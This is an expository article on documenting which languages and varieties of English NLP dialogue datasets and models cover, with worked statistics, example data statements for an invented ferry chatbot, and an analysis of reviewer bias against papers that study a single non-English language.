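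| Curation rationale | Which conversations the authors chose, and why |
| Language variety | A standard tag and a description in words |
| Speaker demographic | How many people wrote or spoke, with their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social position |
| Annotator demographic | The same facts about the people who labelled or rated the data |
| Speech situation | When and where people talked, to whom, and whether in speech or writing |
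| Text characteristics | Topic and genre, such as complaints to a bank |
| Recording quality | Noise and equipment, for speech |

Only one of these fields describes the language itself, and most of the others describe people and circumstances. These details matter because region, age, schooling and first language all affect how someone uses English, and annotators' backgrounds affect which replies they find rude. Two more fields are for any other information and for the data statements of older datasets that the new one reuses. Later versions, which Bender and Friedman wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major, add fields for preprocessing and limitations.

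The full form of a data statement suits academic papers and system documentation. *Data Statements for NLP* also describes a short form, which summarizes the full form in prose and points readers to it but does not replace it. A data statement covers one dataset, while a dialogue model usually depends on several, so a statement for a model also has to list the languages of its pretraining, tuning and testing data separately.

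### What conferences and the law ask for

ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the ACL's conferences, has authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. One question is whether they have documented their data, including the languages and demographic groups it covers. Under the guidance, authors should "report the language of any language data", even for commonly used test sets. They should also consider whether they tested only a few languages, whether their research gives some languages too much or too little exposure, and where their annotators come from.

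Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they explain why, and a "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. But ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without review if its checklist is misleading or it has no limitations section, which has been compulsory since the December 2023 submissions. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), conferences now publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP 2025, a large NLP conference.

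Publishing a checklist lets readers see omissions but does not prevent them. In an ACL Rolling Review (2026) checklist published with an EACL paper, the answer to the question about languages is blank. The question applies only to papers that use or create data, software or models, so a blank is not always an oversight, but nearly all experimental papers fall into that group.

In the European Union, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's form for this, the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), calls for a description of the languages in the data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages". Those languages include Maltese but not Hindi, which has far more speakers. The form also calls for national, regional or demographic characteristics, but only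 where the information is readily available.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every training stage, from pretraining to tuning. One aim is to help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its training data is, so that they can respect linguistic and cultural diversity. The maximum fine for non-compliance is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

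The law is stricter than the checklist about who must answer, but it requires a less precise answer. The form does not require a company to report each language's share of the data, which languages it tested, or who rated the answers. A company could list English, German and Maltese even if Maltese made up one sentence in a million. A company that becomes the provider of a new model by modifying someone else's describes only the data it added and names the original model. If it tuned a multilingual model on English, a reader needs both models' summaries to see which languages the training data covered.

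### Measuring the languages and checking the filter

A language classifier gives a first estimate of what a dataset contains. Authors should run it on individual messages, since a conversation that starts in English and continues in Yoruba would otherwise count as only one of the two. They should then read a random sample themselves. Suppose they read 300 messages and all are in English. If a share *p* of the whole dataset were in other languages, the probability of this result would be

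(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when *p* is 0.01. The authors can therefore be fairly confident that other languages make up less than 1% of the messages. In a dataset of a million messages, that could still be almost 10,000, so it is more accurate to report the sample than to write "100% English". Developers who tune somebody else's model usually cannot measure its pretraining data at all, and should say so.

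Many datasets contain only English because their creators filtered out everything else. A typical filter estimates the probability that a text is English from its words or letter sequences, and discards the text if the estimate is too low. A filter trained on edited prose, such as encyclopedia articles, can give a low estimate to English that looks different. A Nigerian customer might write "Abeg, any news on my refund?", where "abeg" means "please". In a six-word message, one unfamiliar word can greatly lower the estimate. Unusual spellings and phrases from a second language have the same effect, which fits the wrongly flagged lines that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found.

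A low overall error rate can hide heavy data loss for a small group of speakers. Suppose a dataset has 95,000 American and 5,000 Nigerian conversations, all in English, and a filter wrongly discards 1% of the American ones and 10% of the Nigerian ones. The overall error rate is only about 1.5%, because the filter wrongly discards 950 + 500 = 1,450 of the 100,000 conversations.

Authors can find such losses only by reading a sample of what the filter removed. If much of the sample is English, they can lower the threshold or restore those texts by hand. The statement should give the filter's name, its threshold, and the number of texts it discarded.

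Some kinds of English are probably rare in training data for reasons besides filtering. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that large text collections consist mainly of English from wealthier, better-educated urban areas. One reason may be that people there publish more online. A developer who wants other varieties will often have to collect them deliberately.

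### Which English, and whose

Bender and Friedman ask authors to identify the language variety with a tag from BCP 47, the internet standard for labelling languages, and a description in words. The *datastatement template*, an online form with their explanations, gives the tag "en-US" and the description "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". Authors need both because "en-US" alone covers a Texan farmer's speech as well as a Boston lawyer's letters.

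Varieties of a language can differ in grammar and conversational habits as well as pronunciation. For *MD3*, Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people in India, Nigeria and the United States playing guessing games over video calls. In one game, a player described a picture until their partner could pick it out of twelve. In another, a player described a word without using it or any of five related words. The players all had the same tasks but no script, and their transcribed conversations total about 200,000 words.

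Indian speakers used "done" 219 times to confirm they had understood, compared with six times in Nigeria and once in the United States. Unlike the other two groups, they also used "only" for emphasis, as in "Yes yes chocolate cake only", which an American would take to mean that there was nothing but cake. A booking assistant trained on American conversations might take an Indian customer's "done" as the end of the conversation, when the customer was ready for the next question.

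Eisenstein and colleagues also ran the recordings through a small English version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the recognizer dropped "only" from the five-word remark about the cake, its error rate for that remark would be 20%.

| Country | Speakers' first language | Word error rate | Words skipped in the guessing game |
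|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| India | Telugu | 33.2% | 12.9% |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 38.6% | 23.7% |

The recognizer made 1.7 times as many errors on Nigerian speech as on American speech, but dialect may not account for the whole gap. Most participants used their own laptops at home, and the American recordings had less background noise and possibly better microphones. The recognizer is also old. A statement that reported these error rates without describing the recordings would therefore be misleading.

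The results in the last column are partly due to the test's content. Some of the words to guess were names of celebrities and buildings from popular Wikipedia pages, which are biased towards the West, so the Nigerian players may have known fewer of them. Authors who test several varieties of English should check that the questions suit all the speakers as well as the language.

Even "Indian English" would be too broad a description of this dataset. A company recruited the Indian speakers in Hyderabad, and all of them were native Telugu speakers with good English. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the patterns may not hold for Indians with other first languages.

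Many people who use English with a dialogue model learned it as a second language, and a tag such as "en-GB" does not show this. Reusens and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. Each participant saw a task and the answer the model should give, then wrote the missing part of the request. The researchers gave the prompts to five models of the time, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude.

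On tasks with one correct answer, the differences were small. GPT-4o was right for 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers'. When it had to guess how many stars a food reviewer had in mind, it did better with non-native speakers, at 84% compared with 77%. The models often took native speakers' reviews as more positive than they were, especially those by people who had learned English in Western countries. Which group a model misreads more often can therefore depend on the task.

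Telling a model about the user had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet answered 88% of native speakers' objective questions correctly when told that the user was a native speaker, but only 63% of non-native speakers' questions when told that the user was not. When the researchers swapped the labels, it scored 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers. The label therefore caused the drop, not the quality of the users' English. One reason was that Sonnet sometimes replied in Spanish, French or Indonesian without being asked.

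All five models are now old, and current ones may respond differently. Most participants rated their English as advanced, so the small differences on objective tasks do not show how well the models understood beginners. A language statement should give the speakers' level of English and any user information that the developer puts in the model's instructions.

*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) suggests more detailed questions for speech datasets, based on a review of 220 of them. It distinguishes accent, which affects only pronunciation, from dialect, which also affects grammar and vocabulary. It recommends that dataset authors define each group of speakers, give its share of the recordings, and mark where people switch languages. It also recommends that speakers describe themselves, and that dataset authors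 get their consent before publishing the details.

Detailed descriptions of the writers can endanger their privacy. If only three people wrote the conversations, their ages, home towns and first languages might identify them. Researchers can give age ranges and regions instead. If they took the text from the web and do not know who wrote it, it is better to write "unknown" than to guess.

### Recording the annotators and the tests

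Different groups of people may write a dataset's conversations, label them and judge the finished model, and the statement should describe each group. It should give each group's size, first languages, countries and level of English, and explain how the authors recruited its members. If a language model did any of this work, the authors should name the model and the language of its instructions.

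Authors should list each language and variety they tested, with its score and number of conversations, and name the obvious groups they did not test. An Indian company that reads "Not tested in Indian English" will know to run its own test first, though the model may work well in India. The training varieties belong in a separate list, because a model can be trained on Irish conversations without anyone having checked how well it works for Irish users.

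### Three published statements

Many authors who work only on English put their language statement in the limitations or ethics section. Three dialogue papers show how much such a statement can add and what it can leave out.

In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) taught dialogue models to respond politely when somebody objects to an offensive message. Crowdworkers wrote the objections and the polite replies, producing 7,881 conversations. In 83% of comparisons, raters thought the tuned model's reply was more likely than the original model's to lead to a civil conversation.

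Near the end of the paper, Ung and colleagues say that their models are English-language models and that the workers who wrote the replies live in the United States. They add that other cultures may have different ideas of what is unsafe or graceful, and that their raters came from similar sources. This last detail is the most useful for interpreting the 83%, because people in the United States wrote the apologies and a similar group approved them. The result therefore does not show whether an Indian user would find the same reply gracious or grovelling. The statement gives the workers' location but not their first languages or varieties of English.

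Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, criticized test sets for concentrating on English but, as they openly admit, used 100 English conversations in their own experiment. The paper reports that the three annotators were members of their laboratory, fluent in English, expert in the field, and from similar Western backgrounds, but it does not give their first languages.

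They also argue that the faults in these conversations do not depend on language or culture. That is plausible for contradictions, as when someone flies to London for the first time and later mentions an earlier visit. It is less convincing for common sense. Their instructions for the judging models illustrate a lack of common sense with a remark about drinking coffee as a summer refreshment, but iced coffee is a popular summer drink in Greece.

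Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *Eagle*, collected 2,317 biased, toxic or immoral replies from real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept only English because the other languages had too few examples: 166 in Chinese, 115 in French, 98 in Korean, 82 in German, 67 in Spanish and 46 in Japanese. Papers rarely report such counts, which let other teams judge whether the data would suit their purposes. The Chinese and French examples would be too few for most training, but they might be enough for a small test, since each set is larger than the 100 conversations in the study by Mendonça and colleagues.

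Kaneko and colleagues' language filter reduced the collection from 90,665 conversations to 65,557, a loss of 28%. They name the filter but do not report how many of the 25,108 discarded conversations were actually in English. They also do not describe the ChatGPT users or the four people who checked the labels. A reader therefore knows which other languages are missing, but not which kinds of English the dataset contains.

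| | Ung and colleagues | Mendonça and colleagues | Kaneko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English named in title or abstract | No | No | No |
| Source of the English | Workers in the United States, and earlier conversations with chatbots | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT and unidentified users |
| Human judges | Crowdworkers from similar sources to the writers | Three laboratory members with Western backgrounds | Four people, not described |
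| Other languages | Not counted | Not counted | Counted in six |

### Limiting the claims

Nothing in the titles or abstracts of these papers indicates that they concern English. The abstract of *SaFeRDialogues* reports that the tuned models produce conversations that "human raters deem considerably more likely to lead to a civil conversation". It would be more accurate to say that US crowdworkers rated the models' English replies that way. This wording would be barely longer, and a developer in Delhi who read it would know to test the replies locally.

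Authors can check an abstract by looking for words such as "users", "people" and "dialogue models" and asking which of their tests support each one. If all the users were American students writing in English, the abstract should say so. In a title, the name of the language is usually enough. The conclusion needs the same check as the abstract, because authors who write "English-speaking raters" in the results can easily write "people" in the conclusion.

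Some claims do not need to be restricted to particular languages. If a method halves the memory needed to train a model, the saving is unlikely to depend on the language. But a claim that the model's answers remain as good as before applies only to the languages tested.

### A model statement and three defective versions

FerryDesk is an invented dialogue model whose developers used only English for tuning and testing. A good statement for it could read:

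> FerryDesk is a dialogue model that answers ferry passengers' questions in English. Its developers tuned an openly available model on 5,000 English conversations, 90% British (en-GB) and 10% Irish (en-IE). Forty adults wrote the conversations, and 37 of them had English as a first language. The original model's pretraining data included other languages in unpublished proportions. Three British raters, all native speakers, judged replies to 400 test messages, 200 from British passengers and 200 from Polish speakers with intermediate English. They found 92% of the replies to the British passengers correct, and 81% of the replies to the Polish speakers. The developers have not tested Irish English, other varieties of English or spoken input. FerryDesk may answer messages in other languages, but nobody has checked those answers.

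The number of test messages lets a reader judge whether the gap between the two groups could be chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A careless developer might publish this instead: "FerryDesk answers passengers' questions accurately. In a test with 400 messages, raters judged 86.5% of its replies correct." The percentage is right, but a ferry company in Lisbon could take it as evidence that FerryDesk works in Portuguese. The average also hides the gap between the two groups of passengers.

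A statement can name the language and still mislead: "FerryDesk is an English-only model. British passengers received correct replies 92% of the time." Both sentences can be defended, but the developer has left out that Polish speakers got wrong answers 19% of the time, compared with 8% for British passengers. "English-only" is also ambiguous unless the developer specifies which training stage it describes. A company might assume that the model cannot answer in Polish, and so do nothing to stop it from giving Polish passengers unchecked departure times.

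The worst version may be the one that claims the most: "FerryDesk supports English and more than 50 other languages, although performance may vary across languages and dialects." The developer has copied a list of languages from the original model's documentation. "Supports" suggests that somebody has tested them, and the warning about performance is true of every dialogue model, so it tells readers nothing specific about this one. A company in Gdańsk could offer FerryDesk to its Polish-speaking customers even if nobody has read any of its answers in Polish.

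## Reviewing a paper that covers one language

When a paper covers only one language, whether the missing languages are a fault depends on what the authors claim. Tests in English are enough for a claim about how a dialogue model behaves in English, but not for a claim about dialogue models in general. Reviewers apply this standard unevenly, and the largest study of their comments found far more bias in reviews of papers on a single non-English language.

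### The reviewer's test

A reviewer can compare the languages the authors tested with the languages they make claims about. A claim about "users" or "dialogue models" in the title, abstract or conclusion covers every language unless it is qualified. If the claims cover only the tested languages, a request to test more is only a suggestion. If the claims cover other languages too, the reviewer should point to the sentence that is too broad and let the authors either narrow it or add evidence.

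The ACL Rolling Review guidelines support both parts of this test. Authors need only enough evidence for their claims, and a reviewer who insists on an extra experiment has to explain why a claim depends on it. But the guidelines also tell reviewers to watch for samples that do not represent what the claim is about. One of their examples is a study of language models of a certain size that draws conclusions about all language models, which is the same mistake as drawing conclusions about all conversation from English conversations.

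If a dialogue model is tuned on English data and rated by Americans, but the paper claims a method that "makes dialogue agents more polite", the reviewer can ask for "in English" to be added to the title and abstract, or for a test in a language that expresses politeness differently, such as Korean. Published abstracts can be just as general. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reports that language models did 39% worse on average when a task took several turns of conversation instead of one. Its abstract names no language, so a reviewer would have to check the test data to see which languages the result applies to.

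A paper that studies only Korean and makes no wider claims does not need results in other languages. Barkhordar and colleagues quote a review of a paper that was explicitly about Korean. The reviewer wanted the method tested on Japanese because it is "also an agglutinative language", one that builds words by adding strings of endings. Japanese results might have been interesting, but the paper made no claims about Japanese, so their absence was not a weakness.

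The same protection applies to papers on English. If a paper's title and abstract say that it studies complaints in Irish English, a reviewer has no more reason to demand that it cover Korean than to demand that the Korean team cover Japanese.

Authors can claim too much even when their paper covers several languages. If they test a chatbot in Spanish, French and German and call it "multilingual", readers may expect it to work in Thai or Amharic. The reviewer can ask them to name the three languages in the abstract. The Korean study covers fewer languages, but its authors did not claim too much.

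ACL Rolling Review collects separate scores for soundness and excitement, so a reviewer who finds a narrow study dull can give it a low excitement score without calling it faulty. This separation is useful, but it leaves room for bias because reviewers do not have to give reasons for their excitement scores.

### How often reviewers judge the language

Barkhordar and colleagues studied language-of-study bias, the practice of judging a paper by the language it studies instead of by its scientific merit. They started with 11,680 reviews from three conferences. Language models picked out comments that looked biased, and the researchers added a varied selection of comments that did not. Each comment was labelled by at least three NLP specialists, who could read the full paper and the other reviews because whether a request for English experiments is fair can depend on the paper.

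The final set has 529 comments, of which 439 show no bias, 73 show negative bias and 17 show positive bias. The models had proposed 299 negative and 38 positive candidates, which means many comments that looked biased were fair in context. These counts don't measure how common bias is, because the researchers deliberately gathered comments that looked biased.

To estimate that, they tested six language models as classifiers and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the specialists on 94% of the comments. A classifier that always answered "no bias" would have been right 83% of the time, so the F1 score is more informative than the agreement rate. It averaged 0.87 across the three labels. They then ran the classifier on 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers.

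| Languages studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Rate | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 | 0.37% | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 100 | 14.79% | 71 | 31 |
| Several, with names | 1,913 | 80 | 4.18% | 51 | 31 |
| "Multilingual", or only a number of languages | 595 | 2 | 0.34% | 1 | 1 |
| No natural language | 336 | 1 | 0.30% | 1 | 0 |

A few reviews contain both kinds of bias, so some rows do not add up. The rate of bias, which includes reviews that were too favorable, is 40 times as high for papers on one other language as for English-only papers. For negative bias alone, the rates are 10.5% and 0.35%, a ratio of about 30.

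Most papers have several reviewers, which raises the chance of meeting at least one biased comment. If each of three reviewers independently had a 10.5% chance of writing a negatively biased review, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.105)³ ≈ 28%,

compared with about 1% for an English-only paper. Biased reviews may cluster on the same papers, in which case the true figure is lower.

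Chinese is the only other language with enough reviews for a steady estimate. The classifier found bias in 37 of 352 reviews (10.5%), and it was negative in 31 of them. The rate is 25% for both Bengali (six of 24 reviews) and Greek (three of 12), but these samples are small, and one more biased review among the 12 would raise the Greek rate to 33%. Having plenty of data for a language does not seem to prevent bias, since seven of the 36 reviews of papers on German showed it, all of it negative.

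### Four kinds of unfair objection

Barkhordar and colleagues sorted the negative comments in their labelled set into four patterns. In 62% of the comments, the reviewer demanded results in other languages although the paper's authors had made no claim about those languages. One reviewer objected that a method was "only tested in Chinese, not for other unsegmented languages", meaning languages written without spaces between words.

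In another 16%, reviewers accepted the work as valid but played down its importance, for example because the language's community was too small. In 12%, they wanted a special reason for the choice of language. One asked, "Why restricting it to Sanskrit?" and pointed out that German also forms compound words. In the remaining 9%, they treated English as the standard of proof. One reviewer of a paper on three Chinese dialogue datasets wanted experiments on English datasets to confirm that the method worked.

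These patterns overlap. The example given for playing down importance is a complaint that a study of Ancient Greek may not generalize to other historical languages. That complaint could equally count as a demand for more languages.

A reviewer can catch many unfair comments about a paper's choice of language by replacing the name of that language with "English". Few people would ask why an English study was restricted to English. The check misses unfair demands that reviewers make of English-only papers. Of the 43 negatively biased reviews of those papers, 93% demanded other languages although the paper was classified as not claiming to cover them.

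Positive bias is less common. It is praise for the choice of language that ignores the methods and results, as in "More work in low-resource languages is always good." It makes up a larger share of the bias in reviews of papers that name several languages than in reviews of papers on one. Rates looked high for Marathi, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Swahili, but they were based on few reviews. The only two cases among English-only papers concerned English dialects.

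A reviewer who is pleased to see any Swahili dataset after decades of neglect of the language may overlook that half its labels are wrong, and Swahili speakers then get a worse chatbot. The choice of language can still be a legitimate merit. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a high-quality resource for a language without one may be a significant contribution because of its impact on the people it serves. Praising that choice is fair if the reviewer has checked the dataset's quality and can say who will benefit.

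### Whether vagueness pays

Authors who name several languages face bias in 4.18% of their reviews, compared with 0.34% for those who write only "multilingual" or give a number of languages. At the higher rate, about 25 of the second group's 595 reviews would have been biased, but the classifier found two, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Being vague about the language studied may help a paper get through review. A reviewer cannot ask "Why Sanskrit?" if the abstract does not mention Sanskrit, and calling the work "multilingual" meets the most common demand before a reviewer makes it. If so, authors have a reason to hide the information they should give under the Bender Rule.

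Barkhordar and colleagues also offer a less troubling explanation. Their classifier was given only the title, the abstract and the review, so it could miss bias against languages named only in the body of the paper.

Another possible reason is that the classifier was instructed to treat comments about other languages as fair whenever the authors claimed generality or did not clearly limit their scope. A paper that says only "multilingual" will usually meet one of these conditions, so the classifier would seldom count even unreasonable objections to the paper's language coverage as bias.

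This rule also affects the figure for English. Many English-only papers don't mention English in the abstract, so most objections to their choice of language would count as fair. If only one English-only paper in ten clearly limited its claims to English, the 43 negatively biased reviews would come from about 1,200 reviews instead of 12,125, a rate of about 3.5%. The rate for papers on one other language would then be three times the English rate instead of 30 times. Nobody has measured this proportion, so the 40-fold difference is not a reliable estimate of how much more unfairly reviewers treat comparable papers.

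Even a threefold difference would be a serious inequality. The study also leaves out another one, because a reviewer who is too lenient and lets a universal claim from English-only tests pass leaves no comment to label.

It is also unclear how closely the classifier followed its instructions. When the researchers gave it the title and abstract of a randomly chosen different paper, its average F1 fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. They suggest that reviews usually contain enough information about a paper's scope. The classifier may instead have mostly recognized the typical wording of biased comments, in which case it would sometimes flag a fair objection to a paper that overclaims.

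None of this shows whether vague authors get more papers accepted. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) found that neither the number of languages nor the inclusion of a language other than English had a significant effect on acceptance. This is evidence against assuming that biased comments usually lead to rejection, but it does not rule out harm. Only 1,167 of the 12,606 reviews concerned papers on languages other than English. The analysis also controlled for whether authors had complained about their reviews, which could hide harm done by biased reviews.

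### What else could distort the figures

Most of the public reviews that Barkhordar and colleagues analyzed belong to accepted papers. If biased reviews lead to rejections, the worst cases are missing and the true rates are higher than the reported ones.

Classifier errors matter most where bias is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one fair review in 300, it would produce about 40 false alarms among the English-only papers, nearly as many as the 45 cases it found. The same error rate would produce only two false alarms among papers on one other language, where it found 100 cases. The high rate for those papers could still be inflated if the classifier makes more mistakes on reviews that discuss language, which are probably more common for those papers.

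The type of paper might also explain part of the gap, but the language itself, or how openly the authors name it, must account for most of it. Reviews of papers that present datasets or benchmarks showed negative bias in 2.19% of cases, compared with 0.66% for papers that propose new models. Papers on languages other than English may more often present datasets, but if that were the whole explanation, their rate should not be far above 2.19%, and it is 10.5%.

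### Guidelines against lazy objections

ACL Rolling Review publishes a list of common but weak reasons for criticizing a paper, which NLP researchers call "lazy thinking". One is that authors tested a method only on a language other than English, so it may not work in others. The guidelines respond that "the same is true of NLP research that tests only on English", and that work on any single language has practical and theoretical value. The list also defends narrow topics and says that reviewers should not just copy the authors' stated limitations into the list of weaknesses. Without this last rule, a reviewer could turn authors' open admission that they tested one language into an objection.

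A guideline helps only if reviewers agree on what it forbids. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of review passages labelled by type of lazy thinking, 500 by experts and another 1,276 by a language model. When two doctoral students first applied the official guidelines to 50 passages, their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Fuller descriptions raised it to 0.38, and adding worked examples, with a new set of passages, raised it to 0.52. Agreement between new annotators rose similarly, from 0.32 to 0.48. Reviewers who read the list without examples may therefore disagree about what is unfair.

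The most common type in the dataset was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification. Requests for more languages often take this form, so counting only the language category could miss some of them.

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether pointing out lazy thinking improves reviews. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote the same 50 reviews, both following the guidelines, but only one pair saw labels marking the lazy passages. Judges found the reviews written with the labels more constructive than the originals in 85% of comparisons, and more constructive than the other pair's versions in 70%. With only four writers, some of the difference between the pairs may reflect writing ability. The experiment did not test whether the labels make reviewers fairer to particular languages.

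In the dataset's example of a language objection, a reviewer had doubts about other languages because a paper's evaluation "is done on German data only". Barkhordar and colleagues point out that the review alone is not enough to judge such a comment. If the authors claimed their method worked for all languages, the doubts were justified.

The same problem limits automatic help for reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an optional program that checks a draft review for ten of the 17 listed heuristics. These include dismissing a topic as niche and asking for extra experiments, but not the objection about languages. The program receives only the text of the review, so it could not compare a paper's claims with its tests.

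Assigning reviewers who know the language may help more. A reviewer who reads Korean can notice errors in the Korean data, which is more useful than asking for Japanese data as well. The organizers of ACL 2023 found reviewers who knew the language for 64% of the reviews of papers on languages other than English. They estimated that authors were 1.29 times less likely to report a problem with these matched reviews than with reviews of English papers. When the reviewer did not know the language, authors complained about as often as they did for English papers. This evidence is weak because the overall effect of matching by language was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

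### Is it fair to ask English-only authors for more?

A reviewer is right to object when an English-only paper makes universal claims, but insisting on more languages can still be unfair. Suppose a group compares three tuning methods and trains each five times to allow for chance. Repeating everything in four more languages would raise the number of training runs from 15 to 75. For a dialogue model, the group would also have to find native speakers to judge the answers.

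Many groups lack the computing power for this. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 researchers. Of those who described their equipment, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, the processors used to train models. In the previous year, 57% of all respondents had been unable to run an important experiment for lack of computing power. About a third (34%) often or always felt that the field would have valued their work more with more computing power behind it.

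The survey is old and had no questions specifically about languages. Nobody from Africa responded, so it probably misses some of the groups with the least equipment. Those groups may also have chosen English because the data were free.

The strongest argument for demanding more languages is that narrowing a claim takes almost no effort. If adding "in English" to the title always satisfies the reviewer, few authors will test other languages, and English will remain the default. Testing an existing model in one more language also costs far less than training it again, so a small budget does not always justify testing only one.

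Rejecting individual papers for covering only one language is a poor way to change the field. It puts the burden on whoever submits next, often a student, and, like a quota, it would lead teams to publish results in languages that none of their members can read. Prizes and special tracks reward wider coverage without treating a sound English study as faulty.

Reviewers can base the number of languages they require on the claims in a paper. A company that says its assistant serves people around the world has to test it in more languages than a student who claims only that a method works in English. Reviewers cannot apply a rule that demands more languages from rich laboratories and fewer from small groups, because at these conferences they are not supposed to know who wrote a paper.
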